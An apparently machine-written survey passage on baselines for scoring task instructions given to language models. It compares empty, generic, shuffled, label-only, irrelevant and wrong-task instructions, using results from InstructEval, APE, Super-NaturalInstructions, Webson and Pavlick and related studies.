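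How generic an instruction is depends on the task. Ajith and colleagues' generic instructions included "Complete the problem." and "Find the answer below:". The second comes close to describing a question-answering task but is vague for sentiment classification. It is safer to use several generic instructions and report their average, as Ajith and colleagues did, because picking the best one would turn the baseline into a search for a good prompt.

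### InstructEval

*InstructEval* (Ajith et al., 2023) is still the broadest test of empty and generic instructions. It covers 13 open models from the BLOOM, GPT Neo, LLaMA and OPT families, with 1.1 to 20 billion parameters. Five of its nine tasks are classification (AG News, ANLI, BoolQ, IMDB and tweet emotion), two are multiple choice (HellaSwag and CosmosQA), and two are open question answering (TriviaQA and NQ-Open).

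The researchers compared seven ways of choosing an instruction:

- no instruction;
- a generic instruction;
- an instruction from PromptSource, a public collection of prompts written by people;
- a random paraphrase of a PromptSource instruction by ChatGPT ("ad hoc");
- the paraphrase that the model itself finds most probable ("low perplexity");
- an instruction that APE induced from examples;
- a string of words found by reinforcement learning (RLPrompt), which is often unreadable. One example for AG News is "Tools undergradCam firmwareCam".

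RLPrompt doesn't apply to the two open question answering tasks, so those tasks have six methods. Few-shot prompts contained six demonstrations. The researchers fixed the template for each task, ran each method with five random seeds, and averaged the results.

Raw accuracy varied much more between models and tasks than between instructions, so a plain average would mostly have reflected which models and tasks were easy. Ajith and colleagues instead used the *mean relative gain*. Let $s_{tmi}$ be the accuracy of model $m$ on task $t$ with method $i$, and let $\mu_{tm}$ be the average accuracy of that model on that task over all the methods. For a set of models $\mathcal{M}$, the mean relative gain of method $i$ is

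$$\bar r_{ti} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} 100 \times \frac{s_{tmi} - \mu_{tm}}{\mu_{tm}}.$$

The word "gain" is misleading here because each method is compared with the average of all methods, including the empty instruction. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that accuracy is 12% with the empty instruction and 15% and 18% with two descriptions. The average is 15%, so the relative gains are −20%, 0% and +20%. The first description has a relative gain of zero even though it raised accuracy by 3 points, a quarter of the executor's accuracy with the empty instruction.

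The percentages can also exaggerate differences on hard tasks. If the average accuracy were 8%, a relative gain of −25 would mean scoring only 2 points below average. Since the relative gains for each task add up to zero, one very bad method makes all the others look better.

It is possible to recover a comparison with the empty instruction, however. All the methods on a task share the same models and the same averages, so subtracting one mean relative gain from another gives

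$$\bar r_{td} - \bar r_{t\varnothing} = \frac{100}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \frac{s_{tmd} - s_{tm\varnothing}}{\mu_{tm}}.$$

This is the gain over the empty instruction as a percentage of average accuracy. The table below gives this percentage for three of the methods, calculated from the published figures.

| Task | Generic, zero-shot | PromptSource, zero-shot | APE, zero-shot | Generic, few-shot | PromptSource, few-shot | APE, few-shot |
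|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | +1.3 | +3.6 | −17.9 | +1.1 | −3.3 | −19.5 |
| ANLI | −1.5 | +0.3 | −4.9 | 0.0 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| BoolQ | −2.5 | −3.1 | −3.6 | −1.0 | −1.7 | −0.8 |
| IMDB | +5.2 | +7.9 | +1.8 | +1.3 | +1.2 | +0.1 |
| Emotion | +7.7 | +10.4 | +5.0 | −1.1 | −10.3 | −4.7 |
| HellaSwag | −2.7 | −4.1 | −3.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| CosmosQA | −7.6 | −9.4 | −5.9 | −1.5 | −2.3 | −1.2 |
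| TriviaQA | +1.6 | +20.1 | −1.6 | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| NQ-Open | +19.7 | +47.8 | +30.1 | +0.1 | +0.6 | −0.2 |

Without demonstrations, PromptSource had the highest score on six tasks and the empty instruction had the highest on the other three, BoolQ, HellaSwag and CosmosQA. On those three, the average model did better with no instruction than with one a person had written for the task. The empty instruction was also the worst method on three tasks. Its lowest score was −25.67 on NQ-Open, which consists of factual questions with no accompanying text.

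The empty instruction's score on NQ-Open looks too low. The template labels each item "Question:" and "Answer:", so the task was hardly in doubt, and the models probably lost marks by rambling or answering in the wrong form. A generic instruction like "Solve the following task:" fixed much of this, raising the score from −25.67 to −5.99. APE's instruction scored 4.39, about 30 above the empty instruction but only about 10 above the generic one. Comparing it with the empty baseline alone would therefore make its contribution look about three times as large.

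The generic instruction helped some models more than others, and it did not always score higher than the empty instruction. On the two question-answering tasks together, it raised models with fewer than 6 billion parameters from −15.9 to −0.6, but larger models only from −12.6 to −7.4. The two LLaMA models scored lower with it (−13.3) than with no instruction (−9.7). On CosmosQA, the generic instruction scored below the empty one on average across all the models.

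With demonstrations in the prompt, the empty instruction had the highest score on four of the nine tasks, more than any other method. The choice of instruction also mattered much less, especially for larger models. Among models with at least 6 billion parameters, the best and worst methods were 2.9% apart on classification, 1.2% on multiple choice and 1.1% on question answering. Without demonstrations, the differences were 9.8%, 10.0% and 25.9%. Ajith and colleagues concluded that these models learn what the task is mostly from the demonstrations, and advised leaving the instruction out of few-shot prompts.

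APE's induced instructions did not have the highest score on any task, with or without demonstrations, except on BoolQ in a separate few-shot test that added misspellings and random capitals to the inputs. They scored higher than no instruction on three tasks without demonstrations and on two with demonstrations, both by less than half a percent.

APE may not be to blame for all of these results. The researchers used OpenAI's DaVinci model to write and select its instructions and then gave them to 13 other models, so the test measures how well the instructions transfer. The large loss on AG News may have occurred because a wrong list of categories did more harm than no list. The one APE instruction that they print for that task lists five categories, including "U.S.", but AG News has only four, and "U.S." isn't one of them. Finally, the 13 models had not been trained to follow instructions,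 which alone could explain why instructions had so little effect.

### APE's own comparison

The original APE paper reports a more favourable result. For each of Honovich and colleagues' 24 tasks, Zhou and colleagues put the instruction that APE had selected in front of the demonstrations and compared the score with that of the demonstrations alone. With InstructGPT as the executor, adding the instruction gave comparable or better accuracy on 21 of the 24 tasks.

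This is the right baseline for a few-shot prompt, but "comparable" includes ties. InstructGPT already did well on most of these tasks from demonstrations alone, so there was often little room for improvement. The figure of 21 is better evidence that the instructions rarely lowered scores than that they raised them.

The two papers don't really contradict each other. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, InstructGPT, which was trained to follow instructions, wrote the instructions, selected them by its own scores and then carried them out. The executors in *InstructEval* had not written or selected the instructions they were given, and had not been trained to follow instructions. Together, the results suggest that an induced instruction in a few-shot prompt can be harmless or mildly useful for the model that produced it, and may be worse than no instruction for other models.

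Zhou and colleagues also found that adding demonstrations to the instruction lowered the score on three tasks (rhymes, larger animal and second letter). The clearest case is rhymes, where four of the five instructions APE selected were to repeat the input word. These scored almost perfectly without demonstrations. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers added demonstrations, which showed real rhymes and so conflicted with the instructions. The run with demonstrations revealed that the high zero-shot score came from a description of the wrong task.

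### Runs on newer models

The models in both papers date from 2023 or earlier, and few people would use them as executors now. Published runs on newer models are much narrower, but they suggest large differences between tasks and between settings.

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, tested chat and base versions of Llama 3 on 50 datasets, most of them short tasks such as naming a country's capital or translating a word into Spanish. A larger Llama model wrote candidate instructions from examples, and the researchers kept the five best for each model and task. Without demonstrations, the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 7.7% on average with no instruction and 88.7% with the best instructions. With ten demonstrations and no instruction, it scored 84.6%.

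The zero-shot gain of about 81 points is to be expected on these tasks, since a word on its own could belong to many of them. The gain is somewhat inflated because the instructions were chosen as the best of a large pool. The third figure shows how much the setting matters. Ten examples did nearly as well as the best instructions, so even a perfect description could have added no more than 15 points to a prompt that already had those examples.

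The base version of the same model scored 12.8% with no instruction, higher than the chat version. That fits the idea that chat models score lower on bare prompts because they do something other than complete them. Davidson and colleagues also left out several classification datasets because a short instruction, unlike demonstrations, might not convey the expected answer format. Their average therefore avoids some of the format problems that would affect other empty-instruction runs.

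The empty baseline can be close to zero for an arbitrary rule. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) tries to recover a hidden instruction from a model's outputs. In one test, the instruction was to use only numbers made of the digits 6 and 7. With an empty prompt, about 1% of the numbers in the model's responses met that condition, so almost any success with a recovered prompt must come from the prompt.

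Many recent papers on prompt optimization report a baseline, usually from a non-empty prompt. Yang and Li's "zero-shot" score on gpt-6 comes from a working prompt that their optimizer hasn't yet changed. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) reused APE's recipe as a control for newer optimizers on GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-8B, and also measured improvement from an unoptimized prompt. Such baselines show what the optimizer added to an existing prompt, but measuring the executor's score with no description at all requires a separate run.

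## Shuffling the description or keeping only its labels

An empty run measures how much a description adds in total, but it can't show which part the executor used. A long description of a review-sorting task might raise the score only because it contains the words "positive" and "negative". Three further baselines each keep only part of the information. Shuffling keeps the description's words and length, a label-only instruction keeps the permitted answers, and category data keeps a tag such as "Category: text simplification".

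### Preparing the three texts

As in the empty run, only the description changes.

Shuffling a description means splitting it at the spaces and putting the words in random order, while leaving the template and any demonstrations unchanged. One shuffle isn't enough, because some orders preserve more of the meaning than others. "Subtract the second number from the first" might become "Subtract second the from number the first", which still suggests the correct order of subtraction, or "the first Subtract from second the number", which suggests the reverse. An executor would probably subtract in both cases but might get the sign wrong in the second. It is better to make five or more shuffles with different random seeds, run every item with each, and report the average and the range.

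The label-only instruction lists the permitted answers without definitions. The list comes from the marking code, because copying it from the description would carry over any labels that the describer got wrong. For a task of choosing between two story sentences, Kung and Peng's whole instruction was "Label: 1. Label: 2." When an answer was a sequence of commands, they listed the individual commands. Most open-ended tasks have no such list, so their label-only instruction is blank, which makes it the same as the empty baseline.

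Yin and colleagues presented category data in a fixed template that gave the task's category, type of reasoning, domain and labels, with "generate free text" in place of the labels for tasks that had none. A separate run without the labels shows whether the labels or the other category data helped. Category data can be very informative, since the study's categories included "Spam Classification" and "Text Simplification", which almost fully describe their tasks. A description that beats this baseline has added something beyond the name of the task.

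### How much of the gain each text recovers

*Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022) introduced a collection of 1,616 tasks with written definitions that average 57 words. Yin and colleagues held out 76 of the collection's 757 English training tasks for testing and trained three models on the rest: BART-Large (400 million parameters), T5-Large (770 million) and T5-XL (3 billion). They retrained each model for every condition and kept two demonstrations in every prompt. Each score is an average over three random seeds.

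The scores are ROUGE-L, which rewards an output for containing the words of a reference answer in the same order, even with other words in between. If the longest such sequence has $L$ words, the reference $m$ words and the output $n$ words, the score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}.$$

One task in the collection is to correct "The car's wheel are loose." An executor that copies the sentence unchanged matches four of the five words in "The car's wheel is loose." and scores 80%. One-word labels are either right or wrong, but an executor that answers "Text one" when the correct label is "Text two" scores 50%.

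The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published scores. They give each text's gain over using no definition, as a share of the gain from using the full definition.

| Text in place of the definition | BART-Large | T5-Large | T5-XL | T5-XL, classification | T5-XL, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.63 | 43.56 | 44.26 | 55.64 | 35.99 |
| Shuffled definition | 39.73 | 45.25 | 48.57 | 64.10 | 37.26 |
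| Category data plus labels | 40.48 | 46.79 | 53.21 | 73.43 | 39.24 |
| Full definition | 40.17 | 47.55 | 53.63 | 70.82 | 41.17 |
| Gain of the full definition | 1.54 | 3.99 | 9.37 | 15.18 | 5.18 |
| Share recovered by shuffled words | 71% | 42% | 46% | 56% | 25% |
| Share recovered by category data plus labels | 120% | 81% | 96% | 117% | 63% |

The full definition raises T5-XL's score by 9.37 points over the empty run. The shuffled words raise it by 4.31 points, or 46% of that gain, and category data plus labels raises it by 8.95 points, or 96%.

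The full definition raises larger models' scores more, with gains of 1.5, 4.0 and 9.4 points. BART-Large's percentages mean little because they are calculated by dividing by such a small gain, and a different random seed can change its score by several tenths of a point. All its classification scores were also below the 53.36 that Yin and colleagues got by picking labels at random, so it is a poor executor for judging any description.

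The last two columns break down the 96% by task type. On classification tasks, category data plus labels scored 2.6 points higher than the full definition, so the extra sentences seem to have lowered the score. On open-ended tasks, which had no labels to list, the category data alone recovered 63% of the gain and scored about 2 points below the full definition. Shuffled words recovered only a quarter of the gain.

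Category data may be useful only alongside demonstrations and labels. In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, a similar T5 model trained and tested without demonstrations scored 21.2 when given only the dataset's name and the task category, compared with 45.0 when given the definition. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) also found that training on task and dataset names worked much worse than training on ordinary instructions.

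### Which words matter

Yin and colleagues also sorted the sentences of every definition by content and removed one kind at a time. When they deleted everything about the labels, the remaining 80% of the text was still normal English, but T5-XL scored 43.85, slightly less than with no definition. The shuffled definition, which still contained the label words, scored 48.57. Most of its advantage over the empty run therefore probably comes from the label words, since longer prompts and grammatical sentences didn't help without them.

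Removing the list of label names lowered scores by 15.9 points on classification tasks whose labels had not appeared in training, but did not lower them on tasks whose labels had. Removing the explanations of the labels lowered scores by 6.1 points on the first group and 13.2 on the second. Even if a model was trained on tasks with "yes" and "no" as answers, the instruction still has to explain what counts as a yes in this task, and a list of labels doesn't do that.

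In another experiment, the researchers shortened the definitions at test time without retraining the models. A program worked down the grammatical structure of each definition and deleted every phrase whose removal didn't lower the score on 100 examples. It removed 59% of the text for T5-XL, 66% for T5-Large and 48% for BART-Large. On 100 different examples per task, the scores rose by 1.2 to 2.8 points.

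The remaining text was mostly fragments. It included 80% of the label explanations but only about a third of the main descriptions of the input. A description can therefore get its full score from a minority of its words, and a good score is no evidence that the other words are accurate. The program had the right answers to guide its cuts, so the result doesn't show that any 60% of a description can be removed without lowering the score.

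### Training with only the labels

Kung and Peng trained T5-Large on the same collection with original, label-only or empty definitions. They always included two demonstrations and varied the number of training items per task from 10 to 800. The label-only models did almost as well as those with original definitions. With the larger LLaMA-7B and one demonstration, exact-match accuracy on classification was 59.2% with original definitions and 56.6% with label-only ones. On open-ended tasks, most of which had no definition in the label-only condition, ROUGE-L was 48.8 with original definitions and 45.8 with label-only ones.

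The researchers then tested how well a model could score by knowing only the labels. Before training, T5-Large scored 12.8% on classification. After training on one item per task, it scored 43%, about the same as the 42.6% expected from guessing randomly among the permitted labels. This training had mostly taught the model to give a permitted answer, which it did 97% of the time, up from 27%. With 200 items per task, it scored 52%, so it had learned more than the format.

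The same thing can happen when scoring a description. If a label-only instruction scores far above the empty run, the executor may have worked out the task from the labels, or it may only have started giving answers that the marker accepts. Restricting the executor's output to the permitted labels in both runs distinguishes these cases. When Kung and Peng restricted the output of another model, T0, its accuracy rose from 34.0% to 51.3% with the same instructions. T0 went from about 10 points behind a T5 model trained on the collection to about 4 points ahead.

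They also found a task where the original definitions helped for a bad reason. The task was to decide what a number in a text refers to, and in 94% of the test items the answer began with the label "REFERENCE". The definition used that word eight times and the other labels less than twice each. The model trained on original definitions predicted "REFERENCE" 55% of the time, and the label-only model 4%. The first model therefore scored 33.8 points higher on ROUGE-L, although neither model got any of these answers exactly right. A shuffled definition would probably keep this advantage because it still repeats the word eight times, whereas a label-only instruction removes it.

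### Retraining a model and changing only its prompt

A model that never sees a proper definition in training is likely to learn to do without one, so these two studies don't show that models ignore their instructions. Scoring a description involves no retraining, so the findings may not apply to it.

Kung and Peng trained some models on false examples, which had the right format but wrong answers. With up to 50 training items per task, this did almost no harm. But when they put false examples in the prompt at test time, all their models did worse, especially on analogies such as completing "soda : can. water : ?" with "bottle".

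They also tested Alpaca, a version of LLaMA already trained to follow instructions, in both ways:

| Loss from replacing original definitions with label-only ones | Classification (exact match) | Open-ended (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, retrained for each condition | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Alpaca, prompt changed only at test time | 3.4 | 9.6 |

The method made no real difference on classification, but on open-ended tasks the finished model lost three times as much. In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, by contrast, a model trained with definitions and two demonstrations scored 49.0 when the researchers deleted the definition at test time, and a model trained without definitions scored 49.3. The first model could still use demonstrations, as it had in training. Alpaca was not trained on this collection and had only one demonstration, which may explain its larger loss.

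Demonstrations matter even more for shuffled text. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions*, trained T5 models on normal definitions from the collection and shuffled the words only at test time. Average accuracy over six kinds of exact-match task fell from about 40% to 12% without demonstrations, but only from about 53% to 49% with two. Shuffling whole sentences did little harm in either setting, so it is a much weaker test than shuffling words.

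When deciding whether one sentence follows from another, models given the shuffled definition without demonstrations scored 8.6%. Guessing among the labels would have scored far higher, so the models were presumably giving invalid answers. Shuffled text can therefore hurt performance, and its score won't always fall between those of the empty run and the full description.

Models trained without instructions can also do worse when tested with one. Dukić, Glavaš and Šnajder (2025), in *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling*, trained models to mark names and other items in text without any instruction, then tested them with a normal, a shuffled or a nonsense one. Adding an instruction at test time lowered the scores of models trained without demonstrations, and did less harm to models trained with demonstrations. If an executor has been fine-tuned on prompts without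 instructions, even a correct description may have a negative gain.

### What a high shuffled score means

Suppose a description scores 90%, its shuffled version 88% and the empty run 20% (invented numbers). The description adds 70 points over the empty run, and its word order accounts for 2 of them. The description is still useful, even though it barely beats the shuffled version, because the describer supplied the words and they carry information in any order. If "Write the plural form of the given word" becomes "given plural the Write word of the form", any competent executor can still work out the task. Shuffling is therefore a strict baseline, suited to testing whether the executor uses the sentence's structure, and the empty run is the better zero point for measuring what the description adds.

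Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, checked whether the words themselves are responsible, using written reasoning rather than task descriptions. They gave three recent open models their own reasoning on hard problems and made them answer at once. For comparison, they replaced the words in that reasoning with random ones, drawn according to how often words occur in such reasoning.

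| Exact reasoning text supplied | OLMo-3.1-32B, maths | DeepSeek-V3.1, maths | OLMo-3.1-32B, code | DeepSeek-V3.1, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.0 | 88.7 | 55.9 | 63.5 |
| Same words, shuffled | 77.7 | 89.7 | 0.3 | 27.2 |
| Random words | 0.0 | 2.7 | 14.8 | 20.6 |
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 0.0 |

In maths, the models did as well with the shuffled words as with the original, except for the third model, GPT-OSS-120B, which fell from 91.3% to 62.2%. Random words were almost useless, so the models were using the content of the words. In code, where order carries much of the meaning, shuffling left OLMo worse off than having no reasoning at all. A maths answer is a single number that usually appears somewhere in the reasoning, so it is unusually easy to find in shuffled text. Task descriptions lie somewhere between these cases, and a description with conditions or exceptions ("unless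 the review mentions the price") should lose more from shuffling than one with a single distinctive verb.

Another recent study is weaker evidence against the importance of word order than it appears, because its training did little for the benchmarks even when the instructions were intact. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on instructions with up to 100% of their words shuffled and tested it on normal benchmarks. The fully shuffled version scored 62.3 on a set of hard reasoning tasks and 58.0 on school mathematics, compared with 60.9 and 56.0 after training on intact instructions. They suggest that the model can infer the task largely from the input. But the base model scored 65.8 and 55.8 without this fine-tuning, so there was hardly any benefit for shuffling to remove.

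### Label-only runs on newer models

Recent label-only tests are closer to the practical case because they change only the prompt. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models sort political texts without demonstrations, using either a list of labels or a full codebook that also defines each label. The scores below are F1, weighted by how common each label is.

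| Texts | Mistral-7B, labels | Mistral-7B, codebook | Llama-3.3-70B, labels | Llama-3.3-70B, codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protest reports | 66.5 | 65.8 | 66.4 | 65.2 |
| Party platforms | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.3 | 48.5 |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 44.9 | 54.8 | 59.1 | 70.4 |

The definitions added nothing for the protest reports, which have labels such as "rally" and "march", but added 10 to 11 points for the reports of violence, whose categories depend on who attacked whom and how. All the prompts also described the dataset, so the first and third columns are closer to category data plus labels than to labels alone.

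The researchers then attached each definition to a different label. On the protest reports, Mistral gave the original label 55.8% of the time and followed the new definition 10.8% of the time. On the reports of violence, it chose a third label 65.3% of the time. These results help interpret *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025), which found large drops in performance after swapping definitions and took them as a sign that models rely on definitions. A drop shows that the definitions affected the answers, but the model may not have applied them.

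Invented labels remove the help that familiar names give. Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, asked models to sort 48 short workplace messages by the order of their claims and reasons, using the labels "tomil", "varek", "selmo" and "drava". With the labels alone, nine of ten model configurations scored between 21% and 33%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With definitions in the system prompt, GPT-5.5 scored 100%, Claude Opus 4.8 at least 98.8% and Claude Haiku 4.5 52.5%. The definitions therefore accounted for nearly all of the score above chance, which is rarely true with ordinary labels.

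The exception was GPT-4.1, which scored 45.8% without definitions. In the run that Lin examined, it had used only two of the four labels, and Lin attributes the high score to those two happening to match. That can't be the full explanation, because there were 12 messages of each type, so using two labels without regard to the message would still average 25%. GPT-4.1 got 21 right out of the 24 possible with two labels, so it must have distinguished two types of message and happened to give each the right label. An executor can sort the inputs by itself even when the labels are meaningless, and a second run with the labels reassigned would show whether the match was luck.

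A label-only control can also test the describer. In *Instruction Distillation* (2026), a model writes an instruction for each training image, but it might have used only the name of the image's class and not the picture. The researchers therefore had it write a second set from the class name alone. The instructions written from the images never scored below this second set on either dataset, with anything from 1 to 25 examples. For a describer that sees labelled examples, the equivalent is to show it only the labels and use its description as another baseline.

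## Giving the executor an irrelevant or a wrong instruction

An executor that answers correctly when given a good description may have followed it, or may have done the task it would have done anyway. Researchers can separate these cases by replacing the description with an irrelevant instruction, which specifies no task, or a wrong-task instruction, which specifies a different one. An executor that still does the original task is relying on prior knowledge rather than the instruction.

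### Preparing the two runs

For the irrelevant run, a fluent sentence such as "The ferry takes forty minutes in calm weather" replaces the description. It shouldn't request anything or mention anything connected with the task. It is safer to write five or so such sentences before seeing any results and report their average score, because irrelevant text isn't always neutral and one lucky sentence could distort the baseline. *Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) searched for prompts with no visible connection to the task. The best ones gave Qwen3.5-27B an average of 73.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 68.0% for a program that openly optimized prompts for each task. However, these prompts did tell the model to answer the user's question, so they also worked as generic instructions.

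The wrong-task run takes more preparation:

1. Choose a second task that accepts the same inputs and that the executor doesn't do by default.
2. Check that the executor can do it, by giving it a gold description of that task and marking the answers.
3. Keep only the items on which the two tasks have different correct answers.
4. Put the second task's description in the original prompt and mark every output against both sets of answers.

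Addition and subtraction make a good pair because they usually give different answers. For "32 22", the sum is 54 and the difference is 10. For "7 0", both answers are 7, so that item has to be excluded. If the empty run shows that the executor adds by default, the wrong-task instruction should be to subtract, because an executor told to add would write 54 whether or not it followed the instruction. When it is told to subtract, 54 means it kept to its default, 10 means it followed the instruction, and any other number is an error or a sign of confusion. A task with only two permitted answers has no such third outcome, and an executor that guesses at random will seem to follow the instruction half the time.

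The third step matters because two tasks often share many answers. Suppose the executor follows the wrong instruction on a share $q$ of the items, without errors, and does the original task on the rest. Let $a$ be the share of items on which the two tasks have the same answer, and $c$ the executor's score with the correct description. Its score against the original answers is then

$$S = qa + (1-q)c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{c-S}{c-a}.$$

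If, for example, $c$ is 90% and the tasks have the same answer on 60% of the items, an executor that always follows the wrong instruction still scores 60%. If the tasks had different answers on every item, it would score zero, which is much easier to tell apart from 90%.

Inputs that read like instructions are a poor choice for this run. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, asked models to translate, proofread or rewrite texts that were themselves questions or maths problems, and even the most advanced models often failed to do so. If an executor answers a question it should have translated, it may be treating the input as a request rather than falling back on an expected task.

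### Misleading questions about two sentences

Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 prompts for textual entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The answer was "yes" or "no", and only the text around the two sentences changed between prompts. They tested eight models of 235 million to 175 billion parameters with solved examples. They trained most of the models on these examples, but put 16 of them in the prompt for GPT-3. They also analysed three models without examples, for a total of 11 settings.

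| Type of prompt | Example | Settings, out of 11, where proper instructions did significantly better |
|---|---|---|
| Proper | Are we justified in saying that "..."? | – |
| Misleading, related task | Can that be paraphrased as "..."? | 5 |
| Misleading, unrelated task | Is this a sports news? | 5 |
| Irrelevant | Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. | 2 |
| Empty | (the two sentences alone) | 10 |

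Proper instructions nearly always did better than none, but they rarely did better than an irrelevant remark about zoning. Punctuation explains part of this. The irrelevant prompts put the second sentence in quotation marks and added a question mark, as a real question would. When Webson and Pavlick removed these marks, the accuracy of two of the three models they checked fell substantially with irrelevant prompts, but not with proper ones. The marks apparently helped these models treat the second sentence as a question about the first. A check of an execution score should therefore keep this punctuation in the template for every run, including the one with an empty instruction.

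Solved examples teach a model the task whatever the instruction, so the settings without them are closer to the usual execution score. T0++, the most extensively trained model, had learned to follow instructions on many tasks, but not on this one. Without solved examples, it did better with proper instructions than with any other type. But it scored 78% with the question "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with a proper question. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that followed the instruction would always have answered "yes" and scored 52.7%. With $c$ and $S$ both at 78%, the formula above gives $q = 0$. T0++ also scored 72% when the instruction was a remark about how annoying inflections are.

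Some of the other misleading questions were much weaker tests. One of the researchers checked 30 of the training pairs by hand. The second sentence followed from the first in 17 pairs, was an acceptable summary in only five to eight, depending on how strictly one judges, and was a paraphrase in only one. If every summary also follows from the original sentence, a model that faithfully answered "Can that be summarized as...?" would match the entailment answer on 18 to 21 of the 30 pairs, or 60% to 70%. A score in that range would not be evidence that the model had ignored the question.

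With the smallest model, ALBERT, and its best prompt, swapping the answer words "yes" and "no" lowered median accuracy by 22.2 points after 32 examples, a much larger effect than changing the type of instruction.

### People given the same prompts

Webson and Pavlick assumed that people would do much worse with irrelevant or misleading prompts than with proper ones. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023), Webson, Loo and colleagues tested that assumption on Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. They collected 597 responses and discarded the 93 fastest, because very fast respondents tend to answer carelessly. Each person saw one test item and then four control items, with no feedback, so nobody could work out the task from earlier questions.

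There were 194 test items. For the misleading prompts, the researchers chose sentence pairs by hand so that the question in the prompt and the entailment question had opposite answers. In one pair, the passage says that a male rabbit is a buck and a female is a doe, and the sentence after it says that a female rabbit is a buck. The answer to the prompt's question, "Are there lots of similar words?", is yes, but the answer to the entailment question is no.

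The table shows the share of correct answers on the entailment task for one irrelevant and one misleading prompt. In the second row, a high score means that the reader did not follow the prompt.

| Prompt | People | T0++ | Flan-T5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant: the remark about inflections | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Misleading: whether the two texts have the same meaning | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

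When the instruction was an irrelevant remark, people did the entailment task about as well as the models. Each model answered 12 items for this prompt, and the models' scores differ by at most two correct answers. Given two sentences, a yes-or-no choice and no usable instruction, most people compared the sentences, so doing the same isn't evidence that a model misunderstood its prompt.

People and models did respond differently to the misleading prompts. People generally answered the question in the prompt, while T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to do the entailment task instead. Across all ten prompts, GPT-4 was closer to people than the other models were, but its results varied widely by prompt. On the question about meaning, it gave the entailment answer to all five items.

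People did not always follow the instructions either. Two of the control items contained a misleading question, and only the answer to that question counted as correct. Of the 504 people whose responses the researchers kept, 238 got both items right. Those 238 also followed misleading test prompts more strictly than the full group did.

Entailment may also be an unusually natural task for models to default to, as Webson and colleagues acknowledge. They cite an arithmetic dataset on which models scored poorly with irrelevant and misleading prompts. The system message for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also described the input as a short paragraph with a yes-or-no question, so these models had a hint about the task even when the prompt was irrelevant.

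In a small pilot, students each answered 32 items under one instruction. One student was told to judge paraphrases and, without feedback, did so. Another got the same instruction but was told after each item whether the answer was right for entailment, and soon switched to judging entailment. This suggests that demonstrations can change how an executor responds to a wrong instruction, since they also show which answers are right. If the demonstrations show one task and the instruction describes another, following the demonstrations is reasonable, so the wrong-task run is clearest without them.

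### What success with a bad text proves

If an executor scores 80% with a good description and 80% with an irrelevant remark about zoning, it didn't need the description for those items. That is enough to reject the claim that the description produced the 80%, but it doesn't show that the executor ignores its instructions. Most people in the 2023 experiment followed a clear instruction when they had one and fell back on a default when they didn't. An executor that behaves this way gets the same score in both runs if its default happens to be the task in the description.

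The models in the earlier study weren't ignoring their prompts altogether either. If they had been, Webson and Pavlick point out, they would have scored the same with every type of prompt, and they didn't.

A wrong-task instruction can show whether the text controls what the executor does, which an irrelevant instruction leaves open. The text is in control if the executor adds when told to add and subtracts when told to subtract on the same inputs, even if it also scores well with an irrelevant sentence. In the Bayesian account of task inference, an irrelevant sentence fits every candidate task equally well, so it doesn't change their weights. A wrong-task instruction adds weight to a rival task, so it measures how strong the executor's prior expectation is.

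For the same reason, the wrong-task score is a bad baseline for measuring how much a description helps. Suppose an executor scores 90% with the description, 70% with an empty instruction and 5% when told to do the opposite. The description adds 20 points over the empty instruction. The 85-point gap between the description and the opposite instruction mostly reflects how well the executor follows instructions, and it would be just as large for any other clear description of the same task.

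### A learned prompt that reads as another task

A prompt can even appear to describe one task and reliably produce another. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Prompt Waywardness* with continuous prompts, which are lists of numerical vectors that take the place of words at a model's input. A program adjusts the vectors until the model, which stays fixed, does a task well. To read such a prompt, researchers often replace each vector with the word whose own vector is closest.

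Khashabi and colleagues chose a target text $p_d$ in advance and trained the continuous prompt $p_c$ to minimize

$$\ell(p_c) + \gamma \,\mathrm{dist}(p_c, p_d),$$

where $\ell$ is the error on the real task, $\mathrm{dist}$ is the distance from the target text's vectors, and $\gamma$ sets how much that distance counts. The 62 target texts were 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences. The real tasks were five kinds of classification, and the model was a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters.

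On film reviews, accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 91.9% when the prompt had to resemble an unrelated text, and the words recovered from the vectors overlapped with that text by 98%. One prompt for sorting news into topics read as an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts, and it scored 89.2%. The weakest result was on sorting questions by the type of answer they need, where accuracy fell from 88.0% to 86.0% and the overlap was 86%. The average loss of accuracy was about 1.5% of the original figure, whether the prompt had to resemble an unrelated text or a true description of the task.

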